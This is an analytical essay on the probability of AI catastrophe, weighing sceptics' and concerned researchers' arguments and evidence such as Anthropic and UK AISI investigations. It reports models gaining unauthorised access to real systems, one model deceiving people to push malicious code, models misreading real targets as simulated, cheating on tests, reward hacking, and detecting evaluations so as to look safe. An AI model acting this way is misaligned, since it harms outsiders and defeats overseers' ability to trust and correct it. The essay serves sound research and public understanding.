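AI might stop improving because the science is too hard, a scenario called a technical plateau. One objection is that AI systems may soon help to improve AI systems. Another is that millions of AIs with only human-level ability could be dangerous if people gave them control of weapons and much of the economy. Some critics think that larger language models will never learn to plan well, but this would block progress only until someone found a better design. Recent progress has made an early plateau less likely, though AI could still stall at a level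 where it excels at mathematics but can't overpower people.

Humanity might instead ban the development of dangerous AI. Governments would have to agree on the danger, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier causes of such a ban, and they note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. To prompt a ban, an accident would have to be large enough to frighten governments, clearly caused by an AI system and hard to blame on a flaw that engineers could fix.

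In the third story, AI becomes extremely powerful but has no wish to destroy us. Indifference to us would be enough. The philosophers doubt that indifference would last. Companies want AI workers that pursue the firm's interests, which often conflict with other people's, and almost any goal takes energy and materials that humans also use. If a new AI flew off into space and left us alone, its makers would go back to work on one they could use.

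The last story relies on oversight, in which people detect and disable any AI that plans to destroy them. Every method of oversight has a weak point, such as an inattentive supervisor or an off switch that fails, and small risks add up over the years. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

That objection depends on the philosophers' choice to ask about survival over thousands of years. With the same yearly risk, humanity would have about a 93% chance of reaching 2100. The philosophers' definition of destruction also differs from that of AI catastrophe in leaving out a future in which AI systems rule permanently but give people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

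Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the ones before it have failed. The table shows the resulting estimates for five imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau succeeds | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
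| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's overall estimate of the danger is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is probably at least 5%, because they think the objections rule out the strong optimist's confidence. For example, to keep their estimate from exceeding 5%, someone who sees an 80% chance of a plateau or a ban must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if neither happened.

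This argument has the same form as Carlsmith's, except that catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail rather than six premises to be true. Calling the safeguards survival stories doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes optimists say how sure they are of each one. To get a risk as low as 0.12%, the sceptics' final median in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, an optimist would have to give each safeguard about an 81% chance of working. The sceptics were forecasting only to 2100, which makes such confidence easier to defend, especially in a plateau or in oversight. An 81% chance is reasonable for any one safeguard by itself, but it is harder to stay that confident about alignment and oversight in a world where scientists have built extremely powerful AI and governments have failed to ban it.

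People can easily forget that condition. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent at handling AI. In a competent world each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and in an incompetent one each fails 90% of the time. Considered alone, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying those chances for four safeguards gives a 6.25% chance that all of them fail, but the true figure is about 33%, because one failure makes it more likely that the world is incompetent and that the others will fail too. After the first failure, the next safeguard has only an 18% chance of working.

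None of this makes survival an extraordinary claim, since even the believer in alignment, who has doubts about every safeguard, gives survival a 78% chance. But the claim that survival is almost certain does need unusual support.

### Keeping control of something more capable

Those who think catastrophe is likely often begin by asking how people would keep control of machines that are better than humans at nearly everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the fate of gorillas now depends on a more intelligent species. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it.

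Carlsmith finds comparisons with apes suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice.

He thinks AI differs from other dangerous technology mainly because it could work against us. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively evade cleanup. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach that goal.

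People do sometimes control others who are more capable than they are. Patients can dismiss surgeons, and shareholders can replace a chief executive who understands the business better than they do. But they rely on courts, police and rival experts, who are about as capable as the person they restrain. To control very capable AI in the same way, we would probably need other AI systems to watch it, and we would have to trust those systems.

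Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, think that we would fail. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that by far the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it uses up the Earth's resources for some goal of its own and kills everyone in the process. They do not claim to be completely certain. They compare the book's title to a warning given to a friend who is about to drink poison, even though the friend might survive if a doctor performed a miracle.

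Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so their confidence that it would be catastrophic has to come from an argument rather than from past cases. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the probability of ruin above 90% because several things must all go right to avoid it. Researchers must solve alignment, the organisation that builds the AI must manage it safely, and someone must find a way to use it that stops everybody else from causing a disaster.

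This argument multiplies the chances of success, so it is open to the same objection as the sceptic's multiplication. A world competent enough to solve alignment is also more likely to manage the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product suggests. Soares accepts this, but he expects the world to be incompetent. His conclusion depends heavily on that expectation, and the superforecasters expected the opposite.

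### Reasons to expect that control will hold

Sceptics' best replies do not depend on finding AI catastrophe strange. One is that AI will not improve so quickly that we lose control before we can react. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks the idea's defenders have not justified their assumptions about growth.

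*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* describes his dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential 2014 book on superintelligence. Bostrom thinks of progress in this way:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how strongly a system resists improvement. Bostrom estimated from past progress in hardware and software that the intelligence of AI systems doubles about every 18 months. If human effort stays constant, this rate implies that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. If AI systems then took over the work and their effort grew with their intelligence, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and intelligence would soon explode.

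Thorstad replies that over the last fifty years computers have become vastly more powerful, but each improvement in hardware has brought a smaller gain in intelligence. This suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, a self-improving AI would add the same amount of intelligence each year, so there would be no explosion.

Recent evidence is mixed. METR's finding that AI was probably driving most of the latest acceleration counts against Thorstad. But companies have also spent far more money and used far more computing power, and benchmark scores don't measure intelligence. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon cause changes that matter for safety.

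Thorstad's argument weakens the case for sudden catastrophe more than it weakens Carlsmith's case, which does not rely on an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would still help by giving people more time to notice and fix problems.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that AI is easy to control, or at least easier than people are. Developers can read and change every number in an AI system's neural network, and training adjusts those numbers directly towards the behaviour that developers want. They can also test a system in thousands of invented situations. No employer can do any of this to an employee. One commenter on the ordinary-premises post also argues that an AI must respond to its users' wishes to be worth selling, so companies have to improve control along with capability.

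The weakness in this argument is that people can read the numbers without understanding them. Carlsmith notes that developers mostly select systems for how they behave, without directly seeing or choosing the systems' goals. A system might behave well because it shares our goals, or because good behaviour currently serves other goals. Even so, he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, which was one reason he put the probability of serious difficulty with alignment at only 40%.

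Some sceptics think that intelligence itself would help make AI safe. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win. The example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but today's language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human values that a chess program can't.

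Perhaps the sceptics' strongest argument is that developers correct faults as they go. Swoboda and colleagues call a version of it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. On this view, early systems will fail in small ways, developers will lose money and face lawsuits, governments will write rules, and later systems will be safer, even if no method of control is perfect. People have made many other technologies safer this way. Carlsmith agrees that there would probably be a good number of warnings before a trillion-dollar failure, and thought that even a failure of that size would more likely than not stop short of a permanent loss of human power.

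Learning from failures works only if they are visible, survivable and cheap enough to fix. If the safer design costs more or performs worse, careful companies may lose business to careless ones. And if a misaligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to overcome human control, developers could have a long record of success and no useful warning.

These arguments give good reason to think a safe outcome is likely. But each could plausibly fail, so they can't easily justify putting the probability of catastrophe as low as 1 in 10,000.

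### When a very low estimate depends on one argument

A calculation of a tiny risk tells us how likely the disaster is if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we also have to consider the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

The earlier example used this formula, with doubt about an analysis raising the risk from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The effect is proportionally larger for smaller estimates. With the same 5% chance of a flaw, and the same 10% risk if there is one, the strong optimist's estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as large.

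Ord and colleagues developed this point for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Nobody reasons reliably enough to justify such a figure. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

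An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to the last kind of error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In arguments about AI risk, the arithmetic is usually easy, and mistakes are more likely in the theory or the model. A forecaster might wrongly assume that capable systems won't seek power, or might treat safeguards as independent when one weakness could defeat them all.

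Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it can raise the estimate much more than it can lower it, because there is almost no room for it to fall. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower extremely high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% certain, thinks it has a 5% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 50% if it were. Their estimate of the risk drops only to 97.4%, but the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 2.6%. Estimates in the middle, such as Carlsmith's 5%, usually change much less.

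Sceptics can still justify a very low estimate if they have more than one good argument. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. If the risk is 10% when both are flawed and 0.01% otherwise, the total risk is about 0.035%. But the arguments must be independent. The arguments from slow progress and early warnings are less independent than they look, because people may need slow progress to act on the warnings.

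As before, the 10% is an assumption, and a sceptic who has a separate reason to reject it can keep a low estimate.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that we know too little to predict catastrophe. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. Nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was new, and he doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of AI. He also warns that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated future in which society keeps working, so people who argue about AI for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI, partly because the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway.

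The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that would not mean there is a 1% chance that they want to kill us, because the possibilities are not equally likely. Cowen replied, and Alexander answered him again, partly about whether he had misunderstood Cowen's original essay.

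Alexander is right that uncertainty is no reason for confidence. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* observed that radical uncertainty should temper both optimism and pessimism. Cowen's point about imagination is also good, and Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

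Many different scenarios could lead to extinction, and many others to survival, so the weakness of any one scenario doesn't settle how likely either outcome is. Cowen's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust detailed stories about AI, whether they end well or badly, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

Ignorance doesn't give us a probability of 50% either. Alexander says that if we're totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it even odds, but his example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of nonsense words. Applied to AI, the rule would give different answers depending on how we divided the future into possible outcomes.

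We also know much more about AI than about bloxors. Companies want to build very capable systems, developers can test them, and people have strong reasons to stay alive. Alexander himself put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question for a long time.

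## What evidence could settle the matter and what has been found

Alexander and the sceptics reached their estimates of 33% and 0.12% mostly by thinking, so evidence that both could check would help. The catastrophe itself can't serve as that evidence, because by then it would be too late for anyone to use it.

### Whether the claim can be tested

Andreessen complains that nobody can test the claim, and he is right about extinction itself. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that we shouldn't test this directly unless we are already confident that AI won't cause human extinction. Less direct experiments can be dangerous too, because most of them require someone to build powerful AI first.

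When scientists can't repeat an event, they test what else their theory implies. The impact that killed the dinosaurs, for example, should have left a crater of the right age, and geologists found one.

The case for AI catastrophe also has implications that people can check before any catastrophe occurs. If it is right, training should sometimes produce systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Those systems would take access and resources that nobody gave them when this helped them reach their goals, and they would behave better when they detected supervision. These problems would also persist as systems became more capable. The case would be much weaker if increasingly capable systems stayed within their limits for years, whether or not they were supervised. If the sceptics are right, developers will, for instance, find faults while they are small, and later systems will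 have fewer of them.

No safe experiment can test whether people would regain control after AI systems had already done enormous damage, so these checks would leave open the question on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

Kovarik and colleagues looked for a way to study the danger with mathematical models instead. They take no position on whether it is real. They examine a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) The argument for the hypothesis has four steps:

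1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources.
3. Taken far enough, this will kill people, who depend on those surroundings.
4. Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough AI, which could act through people, build other systems, disable the restrictions or do something its designers had not foreseen.

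A model can test this argument only if it includes the features the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model can be wrong about a great deal and still help settle that dispute, but only if its Moon moves. A model of AI risk likewise needs surroundings that the AI can take apart, an outcome that represents extinction, and some way for the AI to get around its restrictions. It can't represent harm to people as just a button marked "harm", and it must be simple enough for experts to find the AI's best strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal.

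The demand that a model be simple enough to solve conflicts with the other demands. Experts can solve toy problems and some kinds of poker, but these include nothing that represents dismantling the world. A detailed simulation of the world could include everything the argument mentions, but nobody could solve it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be "invisible to current scientific methods" whether or not it is real.

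If they are right, the lack of a rigorous proof is very little evidence for either safety or danger, because we would lack one in either case. Their conclusion is also limited in scope. The hypothesis concerns an AI with unlimited power to optimise, which may be nothing like the systems that companies build, and they accept that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments.

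Claims of safety are at least as hard to test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when an adversary tries to make it. Nobody can ethically keep testing until a catastrophe happens, and no finite set of tests covers everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do.

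Even ordinary faults are hard to rule out. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent test runs, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehaviour in such tests is below about 1%. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a standard that Navaie mentions but does not propose for AI. To show by testing alone, with the same confidence, that a model fails less than once in a billion runs, researchers would need about three billion clean runs. Navaie therefore follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that a claim earns credit by surviving severe tests, which it would probably fail if it were false.

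### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions before such tests are complete. The International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, published in February 2026, explains that AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared for serious harm.

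More research eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. The most informative experiments use the most capable systems, which are also the most likely to be dangerous if the concerned group is right. Results also go out of date. When Anthropic published a study in September 2026 of what some of its models had done wrong, it already had newer models to compare them with.

### Arguments, demonstrations and incidents

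Evidence about AI catastrophe comes from theoretical arguments, laboratory demonstrations and real incidents. We can compare them by how likely each would be if AI were going to turn out safe.

By this test, a persuasive argument is weak evidence until somebody observes something that it predicted and its opponents did not expect.

The value of a laboratory demonstration depends on how hard the researchers had to look for harmful behaviour. If they try thousands of artificial situations, they will probably find one in which even a fairly safe system does something terrible. But they can also change one detail of a situation at a time to see whether the behaviour changes, which helps them find its cause.

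Real incidents are unplanned, but to interpret them we need to know how many opportunities there were for one. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four incidents of comparable severity. A few serious failures might occur in that many records even if the models were very safe, but in most of those records the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with access to the live internet.

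A single incident can be much stronger evidence about one system than about the future of AI. For example, a record of a model attacking a stranger's software project is close to proof that the model is misaligned, but it is far weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because developers might build misaligned models even in a future where they learn to fix them.

Suppose a finding is three times as likely if AI will lead to catastrophe as if it will turn out safe. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to 0.3%, and someone who puts it at 20% should raise it to 43%. They agree about how strong the finding is, but the first still thinks catastrophe very unlikely and the second still thinks it a leading worry. The gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to 43. A reassuring finding of the same strength would instead lower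 their original estimates to 0.03% and 8%, and three independent alarming findings would raise them to 2.6% and 87%.

### The state of the evidence in 2023

In 2023, Rose Hadshar of AI Impacts reviewed the evidence for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. One database held more than 70 examples. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The system went round in circles collecting points, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

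No example had been catastrophic, and there was much less evidence for the later steps. Researchers had only a few cases of a system learning a goal that matched its designers' intentions in training but not in new situations, and those cases had other possible interpretations. There were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. Hadshar called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and thought it hard to be very confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

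The lack of evidence would not have reassured people who were already worried, because they could say that the systems of 2023 were too weak, or too poor at pursuing goals over long periods, to seek power. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk, and several said that experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern. One of them agreed with critics that the conceptual arguments were "a weaker form of evidence that's easier to spoof".

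That defence holds only for a limited time. AI agents now work towards goals for many hours without help, so if the argument for power-seeking is right, signs of it should have started to appear.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 all happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company. In each test, a model had to find a piece of hidden information in an artificial network and was told it had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to other people's real systems. Four models did this in seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

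Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers reran the incident, the model engaged with the company's system in 69% of reruns. This fell to 23% when they added a notice saying that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firmer instruction. An internal research model stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from the same point.

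Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. When researchers gave it stronger evidence, its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now attributes them to recklessness about harm and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

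To measure how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test, with a task that no model could complete within the rules. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't estimate the risk in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

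Someone worried about AI catastrophe can see these incidents as an early sign of a general tendency. The models took access that nobody had given them because it helped with a task, as the theory of power-seeking predicts, though on a very small scale. Anthropic's pre-release testing missed the problem. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was at risk.

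A laboratory result supports this interpretation. Reward hacking is a form of specification gaming in which a system earns high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do this more, and in a later simulation that version attacked another company's systems in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models did so. This suggests that training a model to reward hack can also lead to much more serious misbehaviour.

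A sceptic can read these incidents as a fault that testing found and developers can correct. The models were working without their usual safeguards, on tests that invited them to hack. They never pursued anything beyond the assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. The company attributed the behaviour partly to Mythos 5's training, which left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. A version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, and that the incidents shared a lack of monitoring.

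This repair is the kind of learning from failure that sceptics expect. However, Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Mythos 5 with early forms of those exercises and chose the other version, which its staff found much more usable. The company now considers that choice a mistake, and a competitor in a hurry might make the same one.

The incidents could favour catastrophe by more than 3 to 1 only if they had less than a one-in-three chance of happening in a world where AI turns out safe. That seems too low, since the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument predicts small, visible failures. On the sceptics' view, Mythos 5's persistence despite contrary evidence is more surprising than the incidents themselves, and the success of retraining is more surprising on the most pessimistic view.

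Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Independent checks seem to be rare in this field. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim.

### The UK investigation

In AISI's own incident, in July 2026, Mythos 5 deceived people to try to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and in one of 79 runs for all the other models combined.

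The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Those conditions explain how a model could attack real people, but not why Mythos 5 attacked them far more often than other models in the same test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it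 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated, and Mythos 5 used these more than any other model. They found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. A model that was just poor at interpreting evidence would presumably make mistakes in both directions.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the problem was general. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, next to the share with any severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation.

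| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not included |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not included |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not included |

The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ greatly between the two columns because the scenarios and definitions of harm differ. This is a good reason to compare models within one study and to distrust any single percentage.

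Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 did by far the worst and its successors did much better, which supports the idea that the behavior is a correctable fault. The rates for OpenAI's successive models rose from 0% to 32%, which fits a tendency that grows with capability. Both trends are hard to interpret. The reasons in GPT-5.5's output for not going further were mostly practical obstacles, so its 0% may partly reflect a lack of skill. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had treated them as real.

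Milder rule-breaking is widespread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports another AISI study, which gave five models 475 cybersecurity test runs each. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and when asked about it afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. UK AISI treats these cheating rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. The behaviour resembles that of the boat that never finished its race, although the newer systems can often state the rule they are breaking.

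Some results were reassuring. UK AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found none that did so unprompted. When researchers gave models work in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. Such results are more likely if AI is safe, so they should slightly lower everyone's estimate of the risk. The size of the reduction depends partly on whether the models detected that they were being tested.

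### When a model suspects a test

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title phrase to mean an AI system's ability to detect that it is being tested. A system with this ability may hide dangerous skills or make itself look safer than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a deceptive system could appear harmless in tests and then act differently after release.

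Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of safety if a misaligned model can recognise the test, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safe model behaves well in every run, while a misaligned one behaves well in only 40% of runs. Ten good runs in a row then favour safety by more than 9,000 to 1. If the misaligned model recognises the test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does, but still behaves well in only 40% of the rest, it will behave well in 94% of runs overall. The same ten good runs then favour safety by less than 2 to 1.

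Navaie goes further and writes that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. A pass alone can't be, because if failing the test would raise our estimate of the danger, passing it must lower that estimate, even if only slightly. A pass together with signs that the model recognised the test is a different observation, and it can be a reason for concern.

The British and American researchers found that models can have two kinds of suspicion, with opposite effects. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be more willing to cause harm. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in Anthropic's capture-the-flag simulation, its reasoning had treated the situation as fake in some way. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment generally behaves better. The first kind of suspicion could make the rates of harmful behavior measured in laboratories too high, and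 the second could make them too low.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people, who it said were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects, perhaps correctly, that it is in a simulation.

The second kind of suspicion makes it hard to interpret the improvement in newer Claude models. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, so it probably wasn't behaving badly because it thought it was being tested. Its successors mentioned that possibility far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the successors' conduct.

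Anthropic's case for better training includes the comparison between versions of Mythos 5, in which extra exercises reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic also found that attempts to break out of a simulated enclosure fell from 59% of runs for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. But it measured all of this in simulations too. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. Both could be partly true, so the improvement deserves some weight, but much less than the fall from 60% to nearly zero suggests.

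Researchers can investigate further by altering a model's internal workings so that it stops recognising tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it had the opposite effect. If newer models still behaved well after such a change, that would be much better evidence of safety than passing another set of ordinary tests. Outside evaluators usually can't try this because they lack access to the model's internals. Apollo Research wants companies to provide that access.

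Records of real-world use would also help, as long as people can interpret them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. If that continues, evidence about how models behave could get worse as models become more capable.

### What the absence of disaster shows

No AI system has come close to causing a catastrophe. Sceptics expected this, but so did most of the concerned group, because they thought the danger would come from systems more capable than today's. The lack of a catastrophe so far therefore does little to show which side is right.

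The absence of an AI catastrophe so far counts against anyone who expected one early. Suppose two people in 2021 both put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, but one put the chance of it happening by the end of 2026 at 2% and the other at 10%. If 2026 ends without a catastrophe and they have learned nothing else, the first should lower the 20% estimate only to about 18%, and the second to about 11%.

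The absence of smaller disasters is more informative, because some people worried about AI catastrophe expected those to come first. AI agents have become common without causing mass deaths or damage anywhere near a trillion dollars, so anyone who predicted either by now should be less worried. But there is reason for more worry if someone was confident that no commercial model would attack strangers against the wishes of its developers and testers.

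## How the size of the stakes changes the evidence needed

People often prepare for things they don't expect to happen. A family insures its house against fire, for example, although the house will probably never burn down. People can need much less evidence to act on a claim than to believe it, depending on what they could lose and what they would give up to take the precaution.

### The action threshold

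Suppose AI catastrophe has a probability p and would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would remove a fraction r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution reduces this by r × p × L, so it is worth taking if that saving is greater than C, which means if:

p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. Cost and loss must be in the same units, such as per cent of a year's world output. If a precaution costs 1% of a year's output and halves the risk of losing 1,000%, or ten years' output, the threshold is 0.2%. This lies between the sceptics' final median forecast of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so the concerned group should take the precaution and the sceptics should refuse it. If the loss is 10,000%, the threshold falls to 0.02% and both groups should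 act, although their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 150.

The stakes change how far an estimate has to move before it affects a decision, though they don't make catastrophe more probable or any finding stronger. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 830 to think it as likely as not. If the threshold for acting is 0.2%, the same sceptic would need a ratio of only about 1.7 to reach it, which one modest finding could supply. If the threshold is 0.02%, the sceptic needs no further evidence to act, and would need evidence of about 6 to 1 in favour of safety to justify refusing.

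The formula compares average losses, but people often pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy insurance from a profitable company. Taking this into account lowers the threshold. The threshold is higher if the precaution barely works. If the precaution in the first example removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be 100%, and even someone certain of catastrophe would have no reason to pay for it.

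### Benefits lost through delay

Some precautions, such as a pause in development, also delay the good that AI could do, and those lost benefits count against them just as spending does. The table shows the effect of lost benefits on a precaution that halves the risk and costs 1 in direct spending.

| Benefits lost through delay | Total cost | Possible loss | Threshold | Sceptic at 0.12% | Concerned participant at 20% |
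|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% | refuses | acts |
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.02% | acts | acts |
| 9 | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | refuses | acts |
| 9 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.2% | refuses | acts |
| 199 | 200 | 1,000 | 40% | refuses | refuses |
| 199 | 200 | 10,000 | 4% | refuses | acts |

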